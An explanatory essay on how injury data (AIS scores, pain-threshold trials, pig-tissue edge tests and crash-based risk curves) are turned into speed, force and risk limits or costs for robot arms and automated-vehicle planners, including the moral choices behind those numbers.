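# Turning Measured Human Injury into Limits and Costs for Robots and Vehicles

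## From an injury to a number a machine can use

Industrial robot arms and automated cars can injure the people who work, walk or ride around or in them. The software that steers such a machine, its controller, works only with numbers, such as distances, speeds, forces and times. For the controller to take a crushed finger or a broken leg into account, designers have to express the injury as a number too, either a limit the machine may not exceed or a penalty the controller is designed to keep low. To set that number, they draw on pain experiments, crash records and trauma medicine. They also need decisions that no experiment supplies, such as how much risk to a stranger is acceptable in exchange for a shorter journey.

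A robot arm's gripper may strike a worker's hand as the worker reaches for parts the arm is placing on a bench. An automated car that comes up behind a cyclist on a country road has to either pass or stay behind. In both cases, the controller has to act before there is any injury to observe. Even after an injury, nobody knows how severe it is until hospital staff have examined the patient.

The controller has to predict the injury from quantities it can compute before contact. These include the arm's speed, the part of the person's body in its way, and the arm's *effective mass*, which is the mass it presents at the point and in the direction of contact. *On making robots understand safety* (2012) describes software that derives a safe velocity from the arm's inertia, speed and shape at each place where it might hit someone.

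A common quantity for vehicles is *delta-v*, the change in a vehicle's velocity during a crash. When both parties travel in the same direction and move together after the impact, each party's delta-v is the difference between their initial speeds multiplied by the other party's share of the total mass. If a car weighing 1,500 kg and travelling at 50 km/h runs into a cyclist doing 20 km/h, who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's velocity changes by about 28 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h. The cyclist also has no bodywork, seatbelt or airbag to absorb any of the energy, as the European Commission points out in its road safety material.

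### Scoring injuries

Crash researchers rank injuries on the *Abbreviated Injury Scale*, or AIS, which the Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine (AAAM) owns. According to the AAAM's position statement *Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS)*, experts agree on a severity for each injury, from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal). A superficial cut to the face scores 1, a broken collarbone 2 and a fracture at the base of the skull 3.

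An AIS score describes a single injury, but people in crashes tend to have several. The *Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale*, or MAIS, is a person's highest AIS score. A cyclist with all three of the injuries just mentioned has a MAIS of 3, and so does a cyclist with the skull fracture alone. In January 2013 the European Commission and a group of national road safety officials agreed to define a "serious injury" as MAIS 3 or above, usually written MAIS3+. Much of the work on vehicles now uses that cut-off.

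According to AAAM's *AIS FAQ's*, coders give a score of 6 only to specific injuries, so a 6 does not mean that the patient died. Researchers who want every death in their top class therefore have to add the deaths separately. *Will it stop?* (2026), a comparison of automatic braking systems in passenger cars, does this with a class labelled MAIS3+F, for serious or fatal.

### From a speed to a risk

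An *injury risk curve* gives the probability of an injury of a given severity as a function of a physical quantity. *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death* gives such a curve for people struck by cars and light trucks in the United States from 2007 to 2009. The average risk of an injury of AIS 4 or worse reaches 10% at an impact speed of 17.1 mph, 50% at 33.0 mph and 90% at 48.1 mph. The risk of death reaches 10% at 24.1 mph and 50% at 40.6 mph.

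Engineers use impact speed here as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the injury itself. A quantity that is closely connected to injury in one setting may not be in another. Car designers have long used the Head Injury Criterion, calculated from the motion of a dummy's head during an impact. In the work behind *Safe Robots* (2007), researchers at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, struck a mechanical head with robots weighing from 15 to 2,500 kg. No robot exceeded the criterion's critical thresholds, so by that criterion alone even the heaviest would count as harmless to the head. DLR concluded that indices of this type, which cover only the moment of impact, are a poor measure of injury in robotics.

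The curve applies once a collision has happened. Before then, the controller also has to account for how likely a collision is. Most of this work defines *risk* as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm expected from it. If a car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of clipping a cyclist, and a clipped cyclist has a 20% chance of serious injury, the risk of serious injury is 2 in 100,000. *Will it stop?* multiplies the chance that automatic braking fails at a given speed by the chance of injury at that speed.

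Multiplying the probability of harm by its severity is only one way to calculate risk. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who write safety standards, defines risk more loosely as a "combination" of the two. Multiplication can give a rare disaster the same risk as a frequent small loss. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016), Goodall gives the example of a nuclear reactor with a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people. The product is one life, the same as for an accident certain to kill one person. Goodall suggests that the value of a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely, which simple multiplication does not allow.

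A *planner* is software that compares possible motions and picks one to carry out. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built one that generates many candidate paths for a car and calculates the risk each path poses to every nearby road user. It follows the best path for one time step, then repeats the process. It measures harm as the probability of a MAIS3+ injury, which it estimates from the two parties' masses and speeds, the angle between them, and the area of impact.

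### Limits and costs

A planner can apply a *limit* that its estimate of harm may not exceed, or it can treat the estimate as a *cost*, which it tries to keep low but may trade against other goals.

Suppose engineers limit the gripper to 0.5 metres per second wherever it could hit the worker's hand. The arm would finish more parts per hour at 0.6 metres per second, but the limit applies however many more it would finish. A limit also does nothing to make the machine useful. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) remark in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that an operator could trivially meet the safety standards by leaving the robot switched off.

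A car that treats risk as a cost weighs the risk to the cyclist against the passenger's time. Goodall quotes values that the US Department of Transportation recommended in 2015, which were $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for saving one person an hour of travel. If passing the cyclist saves a lone passenger 20 seconds, that time is worth about 7.4 cents. A planner that used only these figures would pass if it put the added chance of killing the cyclist below roughly 1 in 127 million, and stay behind otherwise. With two people in the car, the time saved is worth twice as much, so the planner would accept twice the risk to the cyclist. Goodall warns against reading the department's figure as the price of a particular person's life, since its purpose is to rank safety improvements.

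Costs put very different outcomes on one scale. Goodall reproduces an example from a Google patent in which a car stuck behind a truck could change lanes to see the traffic light. Multiplying magnitude by probability gives a penalty of 1 both for hitting a pedestrian (magnitude 100,000, probability 0.001%) and for losing the view from one camera (magnitude 10, probability 10%). The magnitudes are illustrative, but any system that relies purely on costs will give some very different risks equal weight.

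*Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (Gerdes and Thornton, 2016) argues for making some goals into limits, which engineers usually call constraints. A designer could instead give a collision with a pedestrian a million times the cost of a sharp turn of the wheel. But costs that far apart can make the calculation unstable, and they hide the simple priority that the car should avoid the pedestrian however sharply it has to steer.

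Limits can conflict with each other. A car may be unable to both stay in its lane and miss the obstacle ahead. Gerdes and Thornton explain that the usual remedy is a "soft" limit, which holds until no motion satisfies every limit at once. The software then replaces it with a very high cost. Goodall objects that a car bound by rules may behave badly even when it can satisfy them all. It might accelerate for a 1% chance of avoiding a crash altogether, rather than brake and have a mild one. This objection seems right for a rule against all collisions, but less worrying for a limit on speed or risk, which already takes severity into account.

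Geisslinger and colleagues treat risk as both a cost and a limit. Their cost function includes risk alongside travel time and comfort, and they also set a maximum acceptable risk. In their cyclist example, overtaking would exceed that maximum and staying behind would not, so the car stays behind however long the delay. If every available path exceeds the maximum or breaks some other requirement, the planner ignores time and comfort and chooses by risk alone.

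### What measurement can settle

Getting from an injury to a limit or a cost takes seven steps, and only some of them are matters of fact.

| Step | Robot arm and a worker's hand | Car and a cyclist | Kind of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose what counts as harm | The first report of pain | An injury of MAIS 3 or above | Moral |
| Measure it | Press on volunteers' hands until they report pain | Score the injuries in crash records | Empirical |
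| Relate it to a physical quantity | Convert the force into a speed of the arm | Fit an injury risk curve to delta-v | Empirical |
| Set a limit or a cost | A top speed near the hand | A price on risk, a ceiling on it, or both | Moral |
| Weigh severities | A bruise against a broken finger | A broken collarbone against a death | Moral, with help from data |
| Combine people | Two workers at one bench | The cyclist, the passengers and an oncoming driver | Moral |
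| Check the result | Measure the force in a test collision | Compare predicted injuries with recorded ones | Empirical |

The same American pedestrian crash data can give different speed limits, depending on moral choices about how much risk to accept and which injuries to count. Suppose a city wants to hold cars to a speed at which a struck pedestrian has a 10% risk of an AIS 4 injury or worse. That speed is 17 mph. If the city accepts a 25% risk, the speed rises to 25 mph. If it keeps the 10% risk but counts only deaths, the speed is 24 mph.

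The better sources state openly that their limits depend on how much risk is accepted. Autoliv, which makes seatbelts and airbags, summarises its researchers' findings this way: if a 10% risk of serious injury is acceptable, cars that may meet pedestrians should go no faster than 25 km/h, and cars that may meet each other head-on no faster than 55 km/h. The 10% is a convention. Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025) explains that there is no common definition of a life-changing injury and that researchers cannot identify a speed with exactly zero risk, so most studies settle on a 10% risk of a MAIS3+ injury. The foundation accepts that some people will still die or suffer life-changing injuries at the resulting speeds. The ISO and IEC guide includes a moral element in its definition of safety, which is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what is tolerable depends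 on "the current values of society".

What counts as harm is also open to choice. The guide includes damage to property and the environment, but Geisslinger and colleagues leave property out. For robots, Zanella and colleagues ask whether safety should mean only preventing injury or also sparing people pain and discomfort. ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for robots that work beside people, bases its limits on pain. A robot arm generally has to move more slowly to avoid causing pain than to avoid causing injury.

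The empirical steps also involve judgement. AIS scores rest on agreement among experts about how severe an injury is, including how far it threatens life. Designers may also make a moral choice while trying to avoid one. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoid deciding whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. But because their planner counts only the chance of a MAIS3+ injury, it gives a skull fracture from which the cyclist recovers the same weight as the most severe injury on the scale.

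Designers sometimes leave out information for moral reasons, even though it would improve the prediction. For example, a 70-year-old pedestrian has about the same risk of death as a 30-year-old struck at a higher speed, but Geisslinger and colleagues leave age and gender out of their harm model, in line with the requirements of ethics committees. Helmets raise a similar difficulty. Goodall describes a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. A planner that minimised expected injury would always hit the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. Its prediction would be correct, but this policy would give riders a reason not to wear helmets.

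## Measuring pain and injury from robot contact

The limits for a robot arm are based on two kinds of experiment. In one, researchers press on or strike volunteers a little harder each time until the volunteers report pain. In the other, they strike dead animal tissue and look for damage. Dead tissue lets researchers study injuries they cannot ethically inflict on volunteers, such as cuts and broken fingers, but it does not bruise or swell and cannot show when a contact starts to hurt.

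### Slow pressure

Earlier German guidance on workplaces shared with robots took its limits from published literature and aimed to prevent injury. It allowed contact to strain skin and muscle, but not to cause bleeding wounds, fractures or other lasting damage to the skeleton. Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014) note in *Kollaborierende Roboter* that so little was known about these contacts that the limits could serve only as a rough guide. Their team at the university medical centre in Mainz instead measured the *pain threshold*, the force or pressure at which a person first reports pain.

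*Pain threshold map*, a study funded by the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), describes the apparatus used to measure pain thresholds. Vacuum cushions held the volunteer's body still while a machine called an algometer pushed a square plunger, 14 mm across with rounded edges, against a chosen point on the skin. The force rose by 2 to 5 newtons (N) a second; one newton is roughly the weight of a small apple. The volunteer pressed a button when the pressure became painful. Sensors recorded the total force, and a film stuck to the plunger recorded how the pressure varied across its face.

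The Mainz team tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66 at 29 points on the body, in three rounds. Fifty-seven were men and 40 were metalworkers. The median pain threshold was 15 N at the chewing muscle of the jaw and 58 N at the pad of the index finger on the weaker hand. At the finger, thresholds ranged from 35 N at the tenth percentile to 102 N at the ninetieth, and peak pressures varied even more, from 84 to 341 N/cm². Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds than the rest, and age made little difference.

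DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* found that pressing on healthy adults until they feel pain does them almost no harm. It recorded 16 small bruises, on ten people, in 12,047 measurements. All were on the pelvis, thigh or calf, and none appeared before the second round, so repeated pressing may have contributed.

ISO/TS 15066 took its pressure limits for clamping from Mainz. Its drafters estimated the force limits from the literature and regarded them as provisional. According to Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, the permitted force is the pressure limit multiplied by the contact area, up to the force limit. For the back of the non-dominant hand, the specification gives limits of 190 N/cm² and 140 N. A part of the gripper that touches half a square centimetre of skin may therefore press with up to 95 N, and one that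 touches more than about three-quarters of a square centimetre may press with up to 140 N.

There is a physiological reason for having both limits. Signals from the pain nerves converge in the spinal cord, which passes them on only when their sum is large enough. A few strong signals from a hard corner can reach that level, and so can many weak ones from a broad, padded surface.

### Impacts

The Mainz team tested only slow clamping, but a gripper that knocks a hand touches it for a fraction of a second. Between 2015 and 2019, the Fraunhofer IFF, an applied research institute in Magdeburg, measured pain from impacts as well. Its researchers swung a pendulum weighing about 6 or 16 kg at volunteers, at up to 1.25 metres per second. They released it from a slightly greater height each time, until the volunteer said "stop". The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds,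 because people tense their muscles when they see a blow coming.

An impact is over before a person can react to it, so the pain threshold can only be placed between the last painless blow and the first painful one. The researchers used the midpoint as their estimate.

The physicians involved had the team test the arms and legs first. The team moved on to the head and most of the torso only after those tests had shown that painful forces were well below injurious ones. The physicians ruled out any test on the neck muscle, because a load there could affect nearby nerves that control vital functions and make a volunteer collapse. Behrens and Pliske therefore estimated the limits for the neck muscle by multiplying their jaw muscle values by 1.1, the ratio between the two sites in the Mainz data.

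The work produced about 29,000 results from 112 people. Behrens and Pliske give a median threshold of 188 N for a blunt blow to the back of the weaker hand, but individual results ranged from 46 N to 584 N. People generally tolerated more force in a brief blow than in a slow squeeze. Behrens and Pliske propose impact limits that range from 1.1 times the clamping limit at the temple to 2.8 times at the end joint of the index finger.

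The researchers strapped each body part in place, although a worker's arm is usually free to swing away. In a later Korean trial, *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety in worker-robot collaborative operations*, researchers left the limbs free and struck 37 young men on the upper arm and thigh with a wedge and a cylinder. The sharper shape typically caused pain at a lower force, so a single force limit for each body part may not suit every robot. The Korean team also tried to measure pressure with a film but discarded the results, partly because the film was probably too slow to record the peak of such a short contact. Fraunhofer's pressure limits for impacts also depend on a film, so there is some reason to trust them less than its force limits.

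### Conflicting pressure limits

To check their methods, Behrens and Pliske repeated the Mainz clamping test on 11 people, with the same kind of apparatus. People reported pain at fairly similar forces in both studies, but the Mainz pressures were much higher at most points, especially where soft tissue covers the bone. Behrens and Pliske concluded that the Mainz pressures were not people's real pain thresholds and recommended replacing them.

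Eleven people is a small sample, but two Korean trials provide an independent comparison. In *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, Park, Han and colleagues (2019) pressed a plunger of the same size against 15 points on each of 90 men aged 20 to 50. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact*, Han, Park and colleagues (2022) tested all 29 points on 40 men in their twenties, recording when each man first felt pain and then pressing until he could bear no more.

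The table gives the third quartile of each group's results, in N/cm². Three-quarters of the results were at or below this value.

| Point on the body | Mainz, as used in ISO/TS 15066 | Behrens and Pliske | Park and colleagues | Han and colleagues, first pain | Han and colleagues, most bearable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 110 | 124 | 61 | 292 |
| Abdominal muscle | 140 | 40 | 91 | 39 | 167 |
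| Palm, weaker hand | 260 | 70 | 119 | 88 | 273 |
| Back of weaker hand | 190 | 180 | 234 | 148 | 668 |
| Thigh muscle | 250 | 80 | 94 | 71 | 267 |
| Shin | 220 | 210 | 145 | 87 | 341 |

All the later pain figures for the abdomen, palm and thigh are well below the Mainz ones. Park and colleagues' figures are lower even though their volunteers continued past first pain, stopping at 4 or 5 on a ten-point scale, which the researchers described as half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door. That should have made their thresholds higher than those from Mainz.

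The most likely explanation is an error in how the Mainz team calculated peak pressure from the film's readings. The film did not cover the whole face of the plunger, so both German teams had to estimate the pressure in the gaps. The Mainz figures for the abdomen include a pressure of 335 N/cm² and a force of only 36 N. Spread evenly over the plunger's face of about 2 cm², that force would produce a pressure of 18 N/cm². Pressure does rise at a plunger's edges, but soft flesh should even out most of the difference.

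The Mainz pressures also fit badly with the impact tests. If they were right, people's abdomens would tolerate less than half as much pressure in a quick blow as in a slow squeeze, but most other evidence suggests they tolerate more in a quick blow. A film that responds slowly could explain part of that gap, but not the low pressures that Behrens and Pliske found in slow clamping.

The specification's pressure limits are therefore probably too high over soft flesh. At the thigh, the limit of 250 N/cm² is close to the most that Han and colleagues' volunteers could bear.

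### Pain or injury

ISO/TS 15066 bases its limits on pain partly because data on minor injuries are scarce. Park and colleagues give two reasons for the choice: experiments that injure people raise ethical problems, and pain starts before injury, so a robot that stays below the pain threshold should not injure anyone. Their results support the second reason. A dermatologist examined 4,050 photographs of skin taken straight after the tests and found dents, redness and four scratches but no severe damage, and all the marks were gone by the next day.

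The margin between pain and injury is less clear. DGUV states that pain thresholds generally lie close to the onset of injury, but the Fraunhofer team later put the onset of bruising or swelling at about three times the limit for pain.

There is little evidence for that factor of three. Behrens and Elkmann's slides *From Head to Toe* (2019) summarise one source, a pilot study in which researchers struck groups of 14, 4 and 3 volunteers on the arm and hand until a bruise or swelling appeared, waiting more than a week between blows. Magnetic resonance imaging was more reliable than examination by eye, which missed some injuries, so a threshold based on visible bruises may be too high. The slides also list a finding that pain thresholds exceed injury thresholds, the reverse of what the team reported elsewhere. Relaxing a limit on this evidence would be unwise.

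Han and colleagues argue for setting limits by the most pain people can bear, so that robots can work faster. At the back of the weaker hand, the third quartile of force was 96 N at first pain and 460 N at the most pain volunteers could bear, while the ISO limit is 140 N. Few volunteers bruised even at the higher level, and a specialist judged that none needed hospital treatment. Some were still tender to pressure a day or two later, mostly at the base of the neck and the breastbone.

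This shows that young men can withstand a lot of slowly applied pressure without injury. It is weaker support for letting robots cause that much pain. The volunteers had agreed to be hurt, had been told to eat and sleep well beforehand, and could end the test at any time. A worker whose hand is caught under a gripper is in a different position, and may have to return to the same bench the next day.

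Another weakness of pain as a measure is that it depends on the person's state of mind as well as on the force. DGUV notes that the same person's threshold varies between occasions. The teams also defined the start of pain differently, so part of the disagreement between their figures comes from the instructions they gave.

### Edges and pig feet

Tests on volunteers can cover only blunt or slightly rounded shapes. A robot may carry sheet metal or have an unfinished edge, either of which can cut skin at a low force. Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* that the injury data in the 2025 standard for robot installations do not cover edged or pointed objects.

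The researchers struck the front feet of dead pigs 1,080 times. The small rear claws stood in for human fingers, and the front of the foot for the back of a hand. They mounted each specimen on a pendulum weighted like a forearm or a whole arm, so that it could swing away when struck. A second pendulum represented the robot, with an effective mass of 1.4 to 9.5 kg and a speed of 1, 1.5 or 2 metres per second. It carried an aluminium wedge, edge or 1.6 mm thick sheet. They set it to strike at 45 or 70 degrees and slide along the skin, because most accidental contacts happen at an angle.

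The rate of injury was 0.11 at 45 degrees and 0.19 at 70 degrees, a difference too large to attribute to chance. At 45 degrees there were 27 cuts, 31 abrasions and one tendon injury. At 70 degrees there were 80 cuts, 19 abrasions and six tendon injuries.

These rates exclude the most common result, an imprint in the skin, which occurred 154 times at 45 degrees and 255 times at 70 degrees. If imprints counted as injuries, the rates could be as high as 0.39 and 0.67. Excluding them is consistent with the definition used by Kirschner and colleagues, who class skin deformations that subside as no injury. But it is impossible to tell from dead tissue whether an imprint would have become a bruise.

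The researchers calculated the kinetic energy of the robot's pendulum (half its effective mass times its speed squared) to get a limit that a controller could use. The first cuts or abrasions came at 2.68 joules (J) with the wedge, 1.10 J with the sheet and 0.78 J with the edge, so an energy limit holds only for contacts of a similar shape and area.

The figure for the edge is the least reliable. The gentlest impact with that shape used a mass of 1.43 kg at 1 metre per second, or about 0.72 J, so injuries began almost at the bottom of the range tested. Kirschner and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests at lower energies. Until those tests are done, a designer should not treat 0.78 J as safe.

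Designers should not treat these values as the worst case for the other shapes either. Kirschner and colleagues compared the results with their group's earlier tests and found that it took more than twice as much energy to cause injury in sliding contacts as in square-on impacts. Limits for a hand that is free to move should therefore come from the square-on tests.

It is also uncertain how well a pig's foot represents a human hand. Pig skin is between 1 and 6 mm thick, compared with about 2.3 mm on the back of a human hand. Kirschner and colleagues describe pig tissue as robust and expect that human thresholds will be no higher. If they are right, a limit taken directly from the pig data could be too high for people. Even so, these tests are better evidence for sharp edges than any pain trial, because no one could run equivalent tests on volunteers.

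### Which share of people a limit protects

Setting a single limit means choosing a point in the range of the volunteers' pain thresholds. Behrens and Pliske state that ISO/TS 15066 uses the third quartile. Three-quarters of the volunteers had reported pain by the time the load reached that value, so a contact at the limit would hurt most of them.

Zanella and colleagues call the specification's limits "worst-case". That may be accurate for the kind of contact the limits assume, but not for the people they protect. Using the third quartile makes more sense if the aim is to prevent injury and pain serves as an early warning. It is hard to reconcile with the specification's own rule that contact should not go beyond the onset of pain.

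The Fraunhofer team built a statistical model that can give a limit for any percentile. They fitted a log-logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the thresholds at each point on the body. The force *F* at which a share *q* of a group has reported pain is:

*F* = e^(β₀ + β₁*x*) × (*q* / (1 − *q*))^α

Here *x* is the share of men in the group, β₀ sets the median threshold for women, β₁ sets how much higher it is for men, and α reflects how widely people differ.

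For a blunt blow to the back of the hand, the team's values are β₀ = 5.25 and α = 0.26. They set β₁ to zero because they found no clear difference between men and women there. The median threshold is then e^5.25, or about 191 N. At the third quartile (*q* = 0.75), the limit is 191 × 3^0.26, or about 254 N. A limit that hurt only one person in ten would be 108 N, and for one in twenty it would be 89 N. With the same data, moving from the third quartile to the tenth percentile cuts the permitted force by more than half.

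The model becomes less reliable towards the extremes. It gives 58 N as the force that would hurt one person in a hundred, but only 40 people took part in this test, so the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

A limit for a mixed group can also hide large differences within it. In the model, men's thresholds for slow, blunt pressure on the breastbone are nearly twice women's. The Fraunhofer team proposed a limit of 80 N there for a workforce that is 70% male. In their model, that force would hurt about 93% of women and 61% of men. Basing the limit on women alone would protect women better but slow the robot down for everyone, and the data cannot show whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

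The standards bodies have an opportunity to reconsider their limits on robot contact. The Robot Report notes that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, took in requirements that used to be in ISO/TS 15066. Work on a new document about biomechanical thresholds and data began in June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, an entry in the project list of DIN, the German standards institute.

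### People missing from the samples

None of these trials included children or anyone over 67. The Fraunhofer team rejected candidates above working age, and its physicians accepted only people without conditions that might cause complications or distort the results. DGUV warns that the Mainz results do not readily apply to people who are ill.

The Korean samples were even narrower. All three included only men, in the impact trial because too few women applied. Han and colleagues excluded people with diabetes, high blood pressure, asthma, heart disease or artificial joints, and anyone who was or might become pregnant. Many people with these conditions work, including beside robots.

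Pain-based limits rely on pain coming before injury. That may not happen for some people in the groups left out, and testing more healthy volunteers would not reveal the problem. Diabetes can damage the nerves in the hands and feet, so that a person feels little while the skin is being harmed. Someone who takes blood thinners may bruise from a contact that barely hurts.

These gaps matter less in factories, which can control who comes near their robots. ISO's standard for robot installations excludes places open to the public or to non-working adults (ISO, 2025). In a shop, a hospital or a private home, a robot arm could hit a toddler or a frail 85-year-old, and the designer would have no measured pain threshold for either.

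## Estimating the chance of injury from crash records

Researchers cannot hit volunteers with cars, so the evidence on vehicles comes from past crashes. Investigators estimate how violent each crash was, coders score the injuries from medical records, and statisticians fit a curve that links the two. Unlike the Fraunhofer team, which chose its pendulum speeds in advance, these researchers have no control over the crash speeds, and many crashes are never recorded.

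### How a collision divides the change in speed

For people inside a vehicle, the usual measure of a crash's violence is delta-v. It follows from the conservation of momentum: the vehicles' total mass times velocity is the same just after the impact as just before it, provided that outside forces such as tyre friction are small by comparison. If two vehicles with masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ and velocities *v*₁ and *v*₂ lock together, they share a final velocity *v*′:

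*m*₁*v*₁ + *m*₂*v*₂ = (*m*₁ + *m*₂)*v*′

Solving for *v*′ and subtracting *v*₁ gives the size of the first vehicle's change in velocity:

Δ*v*₁ = |*v*₁ − *v*₂| × *m*₂ / (*m*₁ + *m*₂)

The formula for the second vehicle's delta-v is the same except that *m*₁ replaces *m*₂ in the numerator. |*v*₁ − *v*₂| is the *closing speed*, the rate at which the two vehicles approach each other.

Suppose a 1,500 kg car and a 2,000 kg car collide head-on, each travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), so their closing speed is 20 metres per second. If they stick together, the wreckage moves at 1.4 metres per second in the heavier car's direction. The heavier car slows from 10 metres per second to 1.4, a delta-v of 8.6. The lighter car goes from 10 metres per second forwards to 1.4 backwards, a delta-v of 11.4. Real cars bounce apart a little, which makes both figures slightly larger.

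Both cars were going at the same speed, but the people in the lighter car undergo a third more change in velocity than those in the heavier one. Larger differences in weight are common. According to the European Commission, one car may well weigh three times as much as another, and the lighter car's velocity then changes by three-quarters of the closing speed.

### Fitting the curve

Wang (2022), in *MAIS(05/08) Injury Probability Curves as Functions of Delta V*, fitted a set of curves for NHTSA, the American road safety agency, using crashes from 2010 to 2015. For serious injury in frontal crashes, Wang had usable records on 8,468 vehicle occupants. Each counts as a 1 if the person died or had an injury of MAIS 3 or above, and as a 0 otherwise. There were 600 ones. A method called logistic regression then finds the S-shaped curve under which that pattern of ones and zeros, weighted to represent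 crashes nationally, would have been most probable:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bD*))

Here *p* is the probability of injury and *D* is delta-v in miles per hour. Wang's values for this curve are *a* = −6.9774 and *b* = 0.1620.

The two coefficients determine the odds of injury, which are the chance of being injured divided by the chance of not being injured. The coefficient *a* sets the odds at a delta-v of zero, here about 1 in 1,070, and *b* sets how fast the odds grow with delta-v. Each extra mile per hour multiplies the odds by e^0.162, or about 1.18, and ten extra miles per hour multiply them by about five.

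At a delta-v of 20 mph, *a* + *bD* is −3.74 and the probability of serious injury is 2.3%. The probability rises to 10.7% at 30 mph and 37.8% at 40 mph. In the head-on crash above, the lighter car's delta-v is 25.6 mph, a third higher than the heavier car's 19.2 mph. An occupant of the lighter car has a 5.5% risk of serious injury, nearly three times the 2.0% risk for an occupant of the heavier car.

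A designer may want one figure for the whole collision. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) combines the two cars' risks into the chance that at least one person is injured, treating the injuries as independent once the speeds are known. With one person in each car, that chance is 7.5%.

Curves like these become unreliable where crashes are rare. Wang fitted a separate curve for each level of severity, so the curves can cross. In the set for all crash types, the probability of any injury falls below the probability of a moderate or worse injury from about 57 mph, which is impossible. The curves for rear-end crashes are even weaker because they are based on 2,196 occupants, only 21 of whom died. Wang advises against using them above 40 mph (64 km/h). *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025), which reuses Wang's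 work, accepts the minor-injury curve up to 85 km/h, which is hard to defend for rear-end crashes.

### Why pedestrians need their own curve

*Safe speeds* (Lübbe, Wu and Jeppsson, 2022) fits curves relating injury risk to closing speed for four kinds of road user struck by the front of a car. The data come from the German In-Depth Accident Study (GIDAS), whose investigators go to the scene of crashes. A pedestrian's risk of serious injury reaches 10% when the closing speed is 29 km/h. Cyclists reach the same risk at 44 km/h, motorcyclists at 48 km/h and car drivers only at 112 km/h.

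Momentum accounts for about half of the gap between the pedestrian and the driver. A driver who hits a car of equal weight undergoes a delta-v of only half the closing speed, or 56 km/h in this case. A pedestrian is so much lighter than a car that they take on nearly all of its speed. The rest of the gap comes from the seatbelt, the airbag and the car's crumpling front, which let the driver withstand about twice the delta-v at the same risk. Applying an occupant curve to pedestrians would therefore badly understate their risk, even with the right delta-v. Geisslinger and colleagues fit separate curves for protected and unprotected road users in their planner for this kind of reason.

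Since a pedestrian's delta-v is almost the same as the car's speed, researchers usually fit pedestrian curves to impact speed directly. In *Influence of impact speed estimation errors on pedestrian fatality risk curves*, Rosén and Sander start from a curve they had fitted to 490 GIDAS cases from 1999 to 2007, 36 of them fatal. Every pedestrian was aged 15 or over and was upright when hit by the front of a passenger car. With speed in km/h, *a* is −6.9 and *b* is 0.090. The curve puts the risk of death at 1.5% at 30 km/h, 8% at 50 km/h and 57% at 80 km/h.

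*A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2025) gives a more recent American curve, based on 149 crashes in Michigan and 53 in California, New Jersey and Texas between 2015 and 2022. The pedestrians were aged 16 to 92, and the average impact speed was 43 km/h. On this curve, the risk of a MAIS3+F injury reaches 10% at 24 km/h and 50% at 49 km/h.

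The table compares these results with the older American curve in *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death*. That curve uses data from crashes between 1994 and 1998, adjusted to represent the pedestrians struck a decade later.

| Curve | Crashes | Speed at 10% risk of serious injury | Speed at 10% risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death* | United States, 1994–1998 | 28 km/h (AIS 4 or worse) | 39 km/h |
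| Rosén and Sander | Germany, 1999–2007 | Not estimated | 52 km/h |
| Lübbe and colleagues | Germany, 1999–2020 | 29 km/h (MAIS 3 or above) | 56 km/h |
| Monfort and Mueller | United States, 2015–2022 | 24 km/h (MAIS3+F) | 50 km/h |

Three of the four curves agree fairly well on the risk of death. The older American curve puts the risk higher, although Monfort and Mueller expected pedestrians to be at greater risk now because American vehicles have grown taller and heavier since the 1990s. They point out that the older sample had more pickup trucks (13% against 8%) and also included cargo vans.

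Their method may also be partly responsible. To make the sample match national figures, they count each person with a MAIS of 4 or 5 as a tenth of a case, but each person with a MAIS of 6 as slightly more than one. This weighting would make sense if the national figures recorded every death as MAIS 6. But then somebody who died of an injury scored 4 or 5 would hardly affect the curve for death, which would depend mostly on the most violent crashes.

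### Records that favour the worst crashes

Weights of this kind are needed because crash records nearly always include deaths but may miss a bruised pedestrian. In *Literature review of pedestrian fatality risk*, Rosén, Stigson and Sander found that every paper written before 2000 had used data heavily biased towards severe and fatal injuries, and so had overestimated the risk of death. According to Rosén and Sander, those earlier estimates of the risk at 50 km/h ranged from 40% to 90%. Estimates from data that were less biased, or weighted to correct the bias, were about 10%.

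Suppose a database contains every pedestrian who died but only one in ten of those who survived. The odds of death in the database are then ten times too high at every speed. On Rosén and Sander's curve, the odds at 50 km/h are about 0.09, a risk of 8%. In the biased data, they would be 0.9, a risk of 48%. The slope *b* would not change, but *a* would rise by the natural logarithm of ten, about 2.3, which would shift the curve about 26 km/h towards lower speeds. Counting each survivor ten times would correct the bias.

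Researchers get the weights by comparing their sample with national statistics. In Monfort and Mueller's sample, 113 of the 202 pedestrians, or 56%, had a MAIS of 3 or above, and weighting reduced that share to 25%. The reduction was proportionally larger in Wang's frontal crashes, from 7.1% of occupants to 1.4%.

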